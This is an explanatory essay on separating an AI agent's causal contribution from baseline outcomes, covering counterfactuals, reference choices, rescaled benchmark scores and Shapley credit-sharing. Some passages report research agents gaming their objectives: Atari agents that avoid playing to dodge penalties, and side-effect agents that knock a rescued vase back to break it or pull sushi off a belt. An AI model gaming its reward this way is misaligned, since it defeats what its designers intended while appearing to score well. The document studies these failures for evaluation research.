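# Separating an AI agent's contribution from what would have happened anyway

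## What happened and what the agent added

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in many steps. It reads a situation, acts through tools such as a browser or a database, reads the result and acts again. Developers, customers and regulators judge agents with evaluations, which set tasks and score the outcomes. A good outcome is weak evidence of a good agent if a colleague, a default setting or the passage of time would have led to the same outcome. Working out how much the agent added is a problem of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of actions. The basic ideas of causal inference are decades older than these agents.

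### Agents, episodes and outcomes

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn to act by trial and error. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on the subject, defines the agent as whatever makes the decisions and the environment as everything outside it. The agent acts, the environment responds with a new situation, and this repeats until the episode (one complete attempt at the task) ends and the next begins afresh. A policy is the rule that assigns a probability to every action available in each situation, so an agent with a fixed policy may act differently when the same situation recurs. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, adds an internal state, which the agent updates after each observation and the policy uses to select the next action.

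The boundary between an agent and its environment is partly a matter of convention. By the textbook's rule, anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment, but the boundary can be drawn differently for different purposes. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, treats the agent as the model together with its scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and runs it in a loop. A score on such an evaluation therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and any credit belongs to both.

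An outcome is what the evaluation scores at the end of an episode, regardless of who or what caused it. Anthropic's guide defines it as the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may say it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. This definition sensibly avoids relying on the agent's own report. In the guide's customer-support example, the grader checks, among other things, that the ticket's status is "resolved". That check is enough in a sealed test, where the ticket stays open unless the agent does something. In a live support queue, customers also solve their own problems and human staff work through the same tickets, so a ticket can be resolved without the agent.

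### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Take an invented company with a queue of support tickets. Under its ordinary routine, 60 of every 100 tickets close within a week. With an AI agent working on every ticket, 75 do. (Assume that these rates are exact, so that sampling error can be left aside.)

A ticket scores 1 if it closes within the week and 0 if it does not. Y1 is the ticket's outcome with the agent, and Y0 is its outcome without the agent. The agent's effect on that ticket is Y1 − Y0, which is 1 if the ticket would close within the week only with the agent, −1 if it would do so only without the agent, and 0 if the outcome would be the same either way. If the agent did work on the ticket, Y0 is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened in the same situation if one thing had been different.

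Nobody can observe both what happened with the agent and what would have happened without it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A child who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme cannot also spend that year on the old one, so the effect of the programme on that child is never observed. Holland described two ways round the problem, each resting on assumptions that are usually untestable. A "scientific" solution assumes that nothing else relevant changes between observations. When a light switch is flicked on and off, most people will accept that they have seen both outcomes, unless the light has been flickering by itself. A "statistical" solution estimates an average effect instead of an individual one, using some cases for one condition and other cases for the other.

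The scientific route is more practical with software than with schoolchildren. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a protocol for diagnosing agents' failures, works in a deterministic test environment. It replays the recorded actions up to a chosen step, checks that every observation matches the original byte for byte, and only then tries a different action. This isn't possible with a real customer, who can't be returned to an earlier state. Even in the test environment, replay usually can't establish a single alternative history, because the agent's own policy involves chance. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) stresses that running the agent forward several times after such a change produces a distribution of outcomes.

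For the ticket queue, then, the statistical route is the natural one. The average contribution is

E[Y1] − E[Y0],

where E stands for the expected value, here simply the average over all tickets. That gives 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points. Three figures now describe the same agent:

- The raw success rate is 75%.
- The contribution is 15 points.
- The net share of otherwise open tickets gained is 15 out of 40, or 37.5%. It is "net" because any tickets the agent kept open have already come off the 15.

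The contribution in points and the share gained can rank agents differently. Suppose that on an easier queue, 90 tickets in 100 close unaided and 94 close with a second agent. Compared with the first agent, the second has a much higher raw rate (94%), a much smaller contribution (4 points) and a slightly larger share gained (4 out of 10, or 40%). Which figure to report depends on the use. A manager counting closures per hundred tickets wants the points. Someone asking how well the agent handles the tickets that need it may prefer the share, as long as there are enough of those tickets that a few cases don't change it much.

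Holland also insisted that an effect is always relative to some other cause, so the agent's effect depends on what "without the agent" means. Here it means the company's ordinary routine, though how to choose this reference is a separate problem. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for this comparison. The value of a policy π is V(π) = E[Y(π)], the expected outcome if that policy runs throughout the episode, and its gain is V(π) minus the value of a reference policy. In the paper, the policies decide when a reviewer should check an agent's next step, such as a customer-support agent's proposal to cancel an order, and the reference policy is never to check. The same subtraction works when the policy is the agent's own.

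### Watching a policy and changing it

So far the company has known both rates. Many companies have only a log, and they can draw badly wrong conclusions from it. Suppose the 100 tickets come in two kinds, with closures as follows.

| Tickets | Closed without the agent | Closed with the agent | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 password resets | 48 | 45 | −3 |
| 50 billing disputes | 12 | 30 | +18 |
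| All 100 | 60 | 75 | +15 |

A dispatcher might give the agent every password reset and leave every billing dispute to the ordinary routine. In the log, 90% of the agent's tickets closed (45 of 50), against 24% of the rest (12 of 50). Practically all of this 66-point gap comes from the dispatcher's sorting, since password resets close easily whoever handles them. On those tickets, the agent does slightly worse than the routine would.

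*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) uses do(π) for an intervention that replaces the rule that has been choosing the actions with the policy π and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. In the queue, that rule is the dispatcher's habit, so intervening removes the sorting. A ticket that the dispatcher sends to the agent has a 90% chance of being closed, partly because it is more likely to be an easy one. If every ticket went to the agent, 75% would be closed. The agent's contribution is the closure rate when every ticket goes to the agent minus the rate when none does.

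Observation and intervention can rank the same options in opposite order. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a clinic with two treatments, where only the oldest fifth of patients get the better treatment, and these patients do not recover on either. For one value of the example's free parameter, the records show a recovery rate of 0% on the better treatment and 25% on the worse one, so a system that learned only from the records would recommend the worse one. If every patient got the same treatment, the recovery rate would be 40% with the better treatment and 20% with the worse one.

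Randomization is the standard way to make the replacement in practice. A coin toss assigns the tickets instead of the dispatcher, so the two groups are alike on average. Sawarni and colleagues randomize within an episode, giving each eligible step an even chance of being reviewed. They point out that records of ordinary benchmark runs can suggest where intervening might help but cannot by themselves establish what effect it would have.

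Bareinboim and colleagues distinguish seeing, doing and imagining, each of which requires stronger knowledge than the one before. Reading the log is a case of seeing, and the 15-point contribution is a claim about doing. Imagining concerns a particular case after the fact, such as whether hard braking prevented this accident or whether this ticket would have stayed open without the agent. Even a perfect experiment on the whole queue can only partly answer such questions.

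### Which tickets did the agent close?

Every ticket belongs to one of four groups: closed either way, closed only with the agent (a closure the agent caused), closed only without it (a closure the agent prevented), or open either way. The agent may have caused 15 closures, with the other 60 tickets closing anyway, but the totals are also consistent with other splits among these groups.

1. Tickets closed either way plus caused closures make 75. Tickets closed either way plus prevented closures make 60. Subtract one line from the other, and caused closures exceed prevented closures by exactly 15.
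2. The number of prevented closures cannot be negative, so the agent caused at least 15.
3. Any ticket whose closure the agent prevented is still open at the end of a week with the agent. Only 25 tickets are, so the agent prevented at most 25.
4. Add the fixed difference of 15, and the agent caused at most 40. That makes sense, as only 40 tickets would have been open without it.

Both extremes fit the totals.

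| Group | Fewest caused | Most caused |
|---|---|---|
| Closed either way | 60 | 35 |
| Closed only with the agent | 15 | 40 |
| Closed only without the agent | 0 | 25 |
| Open either way | 25 | 0 |

So the agent caused between 15 and 40 closures and prevented between 0 and 25, and a bigger experiment of the same kind would not narrow either range. In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013) derive the general formulas and show that the limits are sharp, meaning they cannot be tightened without other kinds of data or further assumptions. The same problem arises in studies of medical treatments. According to *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023), people commonly and wrongly suppose that a randomized trial reveals the probability that a patient benefits.

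If we assume the agent never prevents a closure, then it caused exactly 15 closures, and the 37.5% from earlier is the probability that the agent would close a ticket that would otherwise stay open. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. It is often hard to defend, because an agent can send a customer the wrong instructions or lock an account that a human would have left alone.

Here the breakdown by kind of ticket refutes it. On password resets, closures fall from 48 without the agent to 45 with it, so the agent must have prevented at least 3. It prevented at most 5, because only 5 tickets stayed open with it. On billing disputes it prevented between 0 and 12, since only 12 would have closed without it. In total, the agent prevented between 3 and 17 closures and caused between 18 and 32. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) proves that working out the limits within each observable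 group and then combining them gives the tightest range the data allow. The range shrinks to a single number only in special cases, such as when every ticket in a group closes with the agent.

Going by the totals alone, the probability that a ticket picked at random from the 75 that closed with the agent would otherwise have stayed open is between 15/75 and 40/75, or 20% and 53%. Tian and Pearl relate this quantity to the law. Courts have often held an exposure responsible for an illness if it more than doubles the rate, reasoning that the exposure is then more likely than not to have been necessary. The agent multiplies the closure rate by only 1.25, but the totals are still consistent with the agent having been necessary for most of the 75 closures.

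### Competence and danger

The agent succeeds on 90% of password resets and 60% of billing disputes, but compared with what would have happened without it, it makes results worse on the resets and much better on the disputes. A company that went by the success rate would therefore deploy it on the resets. Raw success rates make an agent look better than it is on tasks that usually succeed anyway, and worse than it is on tasks that would mostly have failed.

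The average contribution can hide failures that the agent caused, which matters more as the stakes rise. Kallus imagines a website test in which half of users click under the old design and half click under the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have won over one half and put off the other. So the average effect can be zero even when many people are harmed. For an agent that handles medical appointments or loan applications, the successes it prevented may be what someone most needs to know about.

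When the outcome is a harm, the result of the same subtraction is called marginal risk or uplift. GovAI's policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* reports that the companies building the most advanced models increasingly ask how much a model raises a risk above some baseline, such as a world in which the attacker has no AI model. The brief considers this generally sensible. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* defines its thresholds for weaponization by the uplift a model provides towards a threat scenario. The practice is not universal. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes developers as choosing between marginal risk and a fixed historical standard.

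A raw score can overstate or understate what a model added. Suppose 60% of testers complete a dangerous task with a model's help. If 60% also complete it with a search engine, the model has added nothing on average, however alarming the transcripts look. If the success rate on another task is 5% with the model and 1% without it, the model has increased the number of people able to do damage fivefold, though 5% looks low on its own.

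Evaluators use several methods to estimate what an agent contributed. They run agents that do nothing or act at random, remove parts of an agent, correct scores for luck, and restart recorded episodes with something changed. They also test agents on data from past markets and patients, and run trials that compare people and systems with and without an agent. When a discovery is disputed, they trace how much of it came from other people's work.

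## Choosing what to compare an agent with

The support company compared its agent with its ordinary routine, because customers would otherwise have got that routine. Researchers also compare agents with random button-pressing, an expert or perfect play. The choice matters because the same agent can look competent against one reference and harmful against another.

### Five references for one agent

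In an invented example, a water-treatment plant scores the quality of its output from 0 to 100. Automatic controls run the plant by default and average 80. An AI agent that takes over the valves averages 70. Handing over the valves switches the automatic controls off, so if the agent sends no commands, the valves stay where they are and quality averages 50. Random valve settings average 20. At a sister plant with no automatic controls, an experienced operator averages 90, and the engineers calculate that no policy could average more than 95.

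| Reference | Its score | Agent's contribution | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent deployed | 80 | −10 | Is the plant better off with the agent? |
| Agent present but inactive | 50 | +20 | Once the agent is in charge, do its actions help? |
| Random action | 20 | +50 | Does the agent choose better than chance? |
| The operator | 90 | −20 | Should the sister plant replace its operator with the agent? |
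| Best achievable | 95 | −25 | How much room for improvement is left? |

All of these contributions are valid. An owner deciding whether to install the agent needs the −10. Someone checking whether training taught the agent anything can start by comparing it with random action. On a benchmark, the score of a random or inactive policy is called the floor. An agent may also replace something other than a person. A trading agent, for example, often replaces a plain holding of the whole market.

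Having an inactive agent can lead to different outcomes from having no agent, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the support company's software hides from human staff every ticket it assigns to the agent. If the agent were inactive, many tickets would stay open that staff would have closed had it never been installed. An evaluator who compares the working agent with an inactive one therefore credits it with closing those tickets, even though installing it is what kept staff from closing them.

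### Putting scores on a common scale

Points on one task rarely mean the same as points on another. Researchers therefore often divide the contribution by the distance between the reference and some target:

rescaled score = (V(agent) − V(reference)) / (V(target) − V(reference))

V is the expected outcome, as before. An agent that matches the reference scores 0, one that reaches the target scores 1 (100%), and one that does worse than the reference scores below 0. The 37.5% share of open tickets gained was a score of this kind, where the reference was the ordinary routine and the target was closing every ticket.

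With the operator as the target, the plant's agent gets these scores:

- Against random action, (70 − 20) / (90 − 20) = 71%.
- Against an inactive agent, (70 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 50%.
- Against no agent, (70 − 80) / (90 − 80) = −100%.

A developer could truthfully advertise that an agent goes 71% of the way from chance to expert performance, even if using the agent lowers quality for the owner by as much as using an expert would raise it.

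A small gap between reference and target exaggerates the agent's score in either direction. If the operator's 90 becomes the reference and the best achievable 95 becomes the target, an agent with a result of 70 scores (70 − 90) / (95 − 90) = −400%, mostly because the denominator is only 5 points.

On a single task, changing the reference or the target cannot change which of two agents scores higher, as long as the target stays above the reference. Across several tasks, it can change which agent has the higher average. Suppose two tasks both have a reference of zero, and the targets are 100 points on the first and 10 on the second. Agent A gets 20 points on the first task and 0 on the second, so it averages 10%. Agent B gets 0 on the first and 5 on the second, so it averages 25%. If someone finds a stronger expert and raises the second target to 100, B's average drops to 2.5%, below A's 10%.

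### The tornado forecasts of 1884

Weather forecasters faced the problem of choosing a reference long before AI agents existed. In the spring of 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast twice a day whether conditions in each of 18 districts favoured tornadoes. More than 95% of the forecasts were correct. *The Finley Affair* (1996), a history of the dispute that followed by the meteorologist Allan Murphy, pools the results.

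| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who said "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. If we set that forecaster's score to 0% and a perfect forecaster's to 100%, Finley's rescaled score is (2,708 − 2,752) / (2,803 − 2,752) = −44/51, or −86%.

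Finley does better than chance, but how much better depends on how chance is defined. A forecaster who tossed a coin would have been right half the time, and against the coin Finley scores 93%. A random forecaster who called "tornado" exactly as often as Finley did would have been right about 2,655.6 times on average, and against that forecaster Finley scores only 36%. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, an Australian teaching page on the case, gives the same 36% as the improvement over chance. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle had calculated this figure in 1888, but he thought averages of two such different kinds of forecast were worthless and that taking out chance "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent."

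Doolittle had a point, because a better reference cannot fix a badly chosen outcome. The percentage correct treats a missed tornado as no worse than a false alarm. Finley's forecasts caught 28 of the 51 tornadoes, and a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have caught none. If a missed tornado is k times as bad as a false alarm, Finley's weighted error total is 72 + 23k and the constant forecast's is 51k. Finley therefore does better when k is above 72/28, or about 2.6. Finley's superiors worried that warnings themselves might do harm, so they might not have accepted even this seemingly low ratio. According to NOAA, the parent agency of the US weather service, General William Hazen ended tornado forecasting in 1887 because he believed that predicting a tornado would eventually do more harm than the tornado itself.

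Two other critics asked what forecasts should be compared with. H. H. Clayton objected in 1889 that Gilbert's correction for chance used the frequency of each kind of weather during the forecast period, which no forecaster could have known, instead of its frequency in earlier years. The rule "never forecast a tornado" avoids this problem because anyone could have adopted it in advance. In 1890 Nichols proposed valuing official forecasts by comparing the decisions people made with them to the decisions they would have made from experience and the look of the sky. Those unaided decisions are the no-agent reference, which is harder to beat than chance.

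### Zero for random play, one for a human

The best-known rescaled scores in AI come from video games. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained a system called DQN on 49 Atari 2600 games. They set 0% at the score of a policy that picks actions uniformly at random and 100% at the score of a professional games tester. DQN scored above 75% in 29 of the games.

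Raw scores needed some such adjustment because the range of scores differs widely between games. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), which still uses the 2015 reference values, lists them for 26 games. Random play scores −20.7 in Pong and the tester 14.6, while in Private Eye the two figures are 24.9 and 69,571.3. In Crazy Climber, random play earns 10,780.5 points and the tester 35,829.4. An agent with 20,000 points in that game has 56% of the tester's raw score, but has covered only 37% of the distance between random play and the tester.

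Both ends of the scale depend on choices that the percentages don't show. The tester practiced each game for about two hours, then played around 20 episodes of at most five minutes each with the sound off. The random policy could change its action only ten times a second, roughly as fast as a person can press the fire button. When Mnih and colleagues raised this to sixty times a second, DQN's rescaled score changed by more than 5% in six games.

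The first serious objection concerned the human end of the scale. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde argued that the tester was nowhere near the best human player. On the usual scale, the median human world record is about 4,400%. Rainbow, a successor to DQN, had an apparently superhuman median of about 200% on that scale, but its median was 4.2% when the world records were the target, and it beat the record in only two games. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the agents, which usually had to stop after 30 minutes, while record-holders had played for hours. However, when Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under stricter rules, lifting the time limit raised its median only from 2.61% to 2.83%.

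*Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) also puts the world record, a tougher target than the tester's score, into the same formula. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) counted at least 35 records that the leading algorithms of the time had not broken. The tester's score is a reasonable target for judging whether an agent plays as well as a professional who has practiced only briefly, but it is a poor basis for calling the agent "superhuman".

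These alternatives all still set zero at the score of random play, which can make an agent that does nothing look good. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, observed that random actions in Pitfall! and Tennis lose points more often than they win them. Many simple agents therefore learn to stay put. Toromanoff and colleagues describe agents that learn not to serve in Tennis. As an invented example, suppose that random play in such a game scores −20 and a human scores −5. An agent that does not play and finishes on 0 gets a rescaled score of 20/15, or 133%, and appears better than a human.

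In most video games, little happens without a player, so random play is often an acceptable baseline. But an agent that joins a working plant, company or city starts with a system that people have already built and continue to run.

### What an agent can undo

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes reference points for this kind of situation. They are meant to distinguish an agent that does a little worse than it could from one that does harm, and ordinary harm from catastrophe. Theoretical work usually compares an agent with the best achievable performance, but that comparison can't make either distinction, because an agent can fall well short of the best and still be useful.

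Marklund and colleagues begin with a standard model, the Markov decision process. The world is always in some state, and each of the agent's actions has a transition matrix, a table giving the probability of moving from every state to every other. They add another matrix, P∅, for how the world changes when nobody has deployed the agent. P∅ covers whatever people would go on doing by themselves, and it is separate from the matrices for the agent's actions, including the action of doing nothing.

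The baseline value V∅ is what the designer can expect if the agent stays on the shelf:

V∅ = E[r(S1) + γ r(S2) + γ² r(S3) + …]

Here r is how much the designer values a state, γ is a number below 1 that makes later states count for less, and the states S1, S2 and so on follow P∅ from the moment the agent becomes available. The expectation also averages over the designer's uncertainty about the world and about how to spell out their own preferences. An agent whose expected value is below V∅, which is 80 at the plant, does harm on average.

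A robot that knocks over a vase also produces an outcome below the first reference value, but that isn't a catastrophe. To measure degrees of harm, Marklund and colleagues need a second, lower reference value. They reject the worst possible value because only a capable and malicious agent would produce it. They are concerned with an agent that causes destruction while pursuing something else, as people who clear a rainforest harm its animals without intending to.

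They propose the orthogonal value, V⊥, the expected value of a course of events that has no connection with what the designer wants. Many courses of events meet that description, so they choose the one whose probabilities the shortest computer program can describe. Performance V is then "η-catastrophic", for η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ η V⊥ + (1 − η) V∅.

At η = 0, performance is no better than with no agent. At η = 1, it is no better than in a world indifferent to human wishes. If V∅ > V⊥, the condition rearranges to (V − V⊥) / (V∅ − V⊥) ≤ 1 − η. The left side is the rescaled score again, now with the no-agent value V∅ as the target.

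In a toy example, the world's state is a position on a 48-by-48 grid. The designer wants the state to be near one spot and away from another, both placed at random. Earlier human effort has already brought the state close to the good spot, and without the agent, people move it one step closer 80% of the time until it arrives. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which roughly 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from the further progress people would make. The orthogonal value is 0, because a course of events unrelated to the two spots is as likely to bring the state near one as the other.

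An agent that froze everything at the starting position would therefore be worth 4.1. It would have destroyed nearly half the baseline value (η of about 0.47) by stopping progress that was going to happen anyway, but a before-and-after comparison would show no loss.

The grid cannot show why a fall to V⊥ should be called "catastrophic", so Marklund and colleagues turn to Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. Suppose a player has spent a long time building a city. A program of about 12 symbols can describe a world of random blocks, and another of the same length can describe a world of nothing but air. The city is gone in both. A program that short is unlikely to describe either the city the designer wants or the one the designer would most detest (in their example, one with buildings shaped like giant spiders). The orthogonal value is therefore far below the baseline and far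 above the worst case.

Random action would be a simpler choice for either reference, but Marklund and colleagues reject it for both. An agent pressing random keys in Minecraft would barely affect the city, so its value would be slightly below the baseline. In another environment, random actions might wreck everything, and their value would be close to V⊥. Because the value of random action varies so much between environments, it can't mark where harm starts or how bad it can get. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), an earlier paper by the same three authors, suggests that random action is even less suitable as a standard for danger. It sets out conditions under which an agent that capably pursues a fixed goal causes a catastrophe, while random behaviour is safe.

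The case for V∅ is strong, and V∅ matches the question an owner or regulator would ask. V⊥ is more speculative. The argument about Minecraft is informal, and the shortest program depends on the programming language, although Marklund and colleagues expect any common language to give a similar answer. They also don't say how to estimate either value for a real deployment.

### When the reference shapes behaviour

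Researchers on side effects, meaning the unwanted changes an agent causes while doing its task, faced the same choice earlier. They used the reference to train agents, so a badly chosen one led to bad behaviour as well as a misleading score. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward at every step:

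reward − β × (distance of the actual state from a reference state)

The number β sets how heavily changes count. The experiments combined several measures of distance with each of three reference states, in small grid worlds designed to expose particular faults.

The simplest reference is the starting state, but using it can lead an agent to prevent changes that would have happened anyway. In one example, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person while the agent tries to reach a goal square. The agent can get there just as quickly without touching the dish. But once the person eats the sushi, the world can never return to its starting state, so the agent can avoid a penalty by taking the dish off the belt. Agents learned to do this with two of the three kinds of distance measure. The third kind avoided the problem only by accident. It penalized the agent for being unable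 to return to the starting state, and because returning was impossible whatever the agent did, the penalty was always the same.

Comparing with inaction, meaning the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing all along, removes this incentive, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. But inaction causes a different problem in another world, where a vase is moving along a belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. Under inaction the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent lifted the vase off, collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. Versions that penalized only irreversible losses did not lead to offsetting, because they did not penalize lifting the vase off.

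The stepwise reference is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. Each change then counts only once, when the agent makes it, and the agent gains nothing by undoing it later. With this reference, agents avoided both faults under every distance measure tested. On its own, though, it misses delayed effects. A vase that the agent has just put on a conveyor belt is still intact, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the new reference. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what would follow from the current state and the reference state if the agent stayed inactive, and compare the two outcomes.

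A stepwise reference, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, can excuse harm and give undeserved credit. Suppose an agent is driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. If the agent spills coffee in the car, it goes unpunished, because the crash would have spilled the coffee too. If an evaluator used the same reference to award credit, the agent would earn credit at every bend for not crashing, even if nobody needed the journey and the car would otherwise have stayed in the garage. Having no agent from the start is a better reference for judging a whole deployment. The stepwise reference is more useful for finding out which action had which effect.

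### When other people respond to the agent's absence

"No agent" arguably does not describe one definite situation. If a water plant had no agent, the manager might hire an operator, staff might watch the gauges more closely, or customers might buy their water elsewhere. Their responses would depend on when and how the agent became unavailable.

Suppose the plant's agent has been running for a year, still averaging 70. These invented figures show three ways of being without it.

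| What "no agent" means | Plant's average | Agent's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fails tonight, and staff have forgotten how to restart the automatic controls | 55 | +15 |
| The manager gets a month's notice and hires an operator | 90 | −20 |
| The plant never installed the agent | 80 | −10 |

Each average is well defined, but the objection shows that "no agent" is incomplete until the evaluator specifies when the agent is removed, who knows about it and how long they have to respond. The formal model of Marklund and colleagues can represent these details because the fixed probabilities in P∅ depend on the state, which can include who works at the plant, what they know and how long the agent has been gone.

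Their definition also starts the baseline when the agent becomes available, so it leaves out the effects of anything people did in anticipation. If the sister plant dismissed its operator the week before an agent arrived, the baseline would be a plant with nobody operating the valves, and even a mediocre agent would look like a large improvement.

Krakovna and colleagues point out that inaction can mean never switching the system on, or leaving it on while it does nothing. The difference matters because people who believe that an agent is on duty may not step in, so an idle agent can be worse than none. An experiment that switches the agent off for randomly chosen hours measures how well people cope with a short outage, but it provides little evidence of how they would have organized the work without the agent.

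Suppose two teams could each cover for a missing agent, but each would rather leave the work to the other. Either team might end up doing it, and neither would then have a reason to change. One team may also be much better at the work. Even an evaluator who knew everyone's incentives couldn't determine which team's results to subtract when calculating the agent's contribution. An honest evaluator would report the contribution under both arrangements, or assign probabilities to them and explain where the probabilities came from.

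An agent's contribution can also come out as zero when the comparison includes how other people would have responded to its absence. This happens if staff would have done the job equally well without the agent, even though the agent did all the work. If the agent would likewise have covered for the staff, their contribution is zero too, and no one is credited with any of the result.

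## Sharing credit when several contributors could have succeeded

If each contributor's credit is the actual outcome minus the outcome without them, nobody may get any credit, as happened with the agent and the staff who would have covered for each other. When the work needs both, each gets credit for all of it. Game theorists, lawyers and philosophers worked on both problems long before AI agents existed, and reached different solutions partly because they were assigning credit for different purposes.

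### Too little credit, or too much

In the without-it test, which lawyers call the but-for test, we remove one contributor and check whether the outcome changes. Suppose two AI agents, A and B, work on the same support ticket, and a closed ticket is worth 1 and an open one 0.

- If either agent could have closed the ticket alone, removing A changes nothing, because B closes it. A's contribution is 1 − 1 = 0, and so is B's. The contributions add up to 0, although the ticket is closed.
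- If only A can find the fault and only B can issue the refund, removing either leaves the ticket open. Each agent's contribution is 1 − 0 = 1, and the two add up to 2, twice what the ticket is worth.

An outcome is overdetermined when two or more causes were each enough to produce it. This is most troubling when the outcome is bad. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, imagines ten people who each publish a copy of a harmful AI model, where the first copy does all the damage. Each can truthfully say that the damage would have happened anyway. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, use the term "responsibility gap" for such a situation, in which something has gone wrong that no individual could have prevented.

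### Averaging over every order

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the standard way to divide credit for a joint result. If the contributors joined one at a time, each could be credited with whatever the outcome gained when they joined. A contributor's Shapley value is the average of these gains over every possible joining order.

If either agent could close the ticket alone, the first to join adds 1 and the second adds 0. If the ticket needs both agents, the first adds 0 and the second adds 1. Each agent joins first in one of the two possible orders, so its average contribution is ½ in both cases, and the shares add up to 1.

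In general, let v(S) be the value that a group S would produce without the other contributors. With n contributors in all, the Shapley value of contributor i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of members in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

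Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- *Efficiency.* The shares add up to the value that the whole group produced.
- *Symmetry.* Two contributors who would add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- *Null player.* Someone who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- *Additivity.* A contributor's credit for two jobs taken together is the credit for one plus the credit for the other.

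In the company's queue, 60 tickets in 100 close under the ordinary routine and 75 close with the agent. The calculation needs two more figures. Suppose customers would solve 20 of the problems themselves if nobody worked on the queue, and 50 tickets would close if the agent worked on it without staff.

| Who works on the queue | Tickets closed |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 |
| Agent only | 50 |
| Staff only | 60 |
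| Both | 75 |

The agent adds 30 closures if it joins first and 15 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 22.5. The staff add 40 or 25, so their Shapley value is 32.5. The two values sum to 55, the number of closures above what customers manage alone. The without-it test credits the agent with 15 and the staff with 25, for a total of 40. The company would lose the other 15 closures only if it removed both the agent and the staff, and the Shapley value splits those 15 evenly between them.

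Ordinary deployments would not show how the agent performs without staff. The number of possible groups also doubles with each added contributor, so ten contributors form 1,024 groups. Evaluators therefore usually settle for estimates, including when they rerun an episode to divide credit among its steps.

The answer also depends on what "absent" means, as it did at the water plant. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, work through a collision between two self-driving cars at a snowy junction. Neither car braked. Had they tried, car 1 would have failed to stop 20% of the time and car 2 60% of the time, and they crash only if both fail to stop. Mu and Najib assume that any car outside the group does its best to avoid a crash, which gives these probabilities:

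- Both cars brake: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.
- Only car 2 brakes: 0.6.
- Only car 1 brakes: 0.2.
- Neither brakes: 1.

Car 1's share is the average of 0.6 − 0.12 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.64. Car 2's share is 0.24. Car 1 is more responsible because it was better able to stop. The shares add up to 0.88 because there would still have been a 0.12 risk of a crash if both cars had braked. But if "absent" meant that a car had stayed in its garage, each would get ½, because the crash could not have happened without both cars.

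The evaluator also has to decide what counts as one contributor. Suppose a repair needs both an engineer and an AI agent, so each gets ½. If the evaluator lists the agent's model and scaffold separately, and the repair needs both, the engineer, model and scaffold each get ⅓. The agent's side now gets ⅔ instead of ½ for the same work. Sempere (2020) admits in *Shapley Values II* that this is a defect, because it encourages contributors to split into as many parts as possible.

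### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

Suzy and Billy each throw a stone at a bottle, and Suzy's stone gets there first and shatters it. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's stone would have broken the bottle a moment later, so Suzy's throw fails the but-for test. Philosophers call this preemption, when one cause brings about an effect before another can. The Shapley value also fails to single out Suzy's throw. Either stone alone was enough to break the bottle, so each thrower gets ½ of the credit, even though Billy's stone never hit the bottle.

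Theories of actual causation try to identify what caused a particular event. In 2001 Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed an influential definition in *Causes and Explanations*. They represent a story by variables, with equations for how each depends on the others. For the bottle, the equations are:

1. Suzy's stone hits if Suzy throws.
2. Billy's stone hits if Billy throws and Suzy's stone has not already hit.
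3. The bottle shatters if either stone hits.

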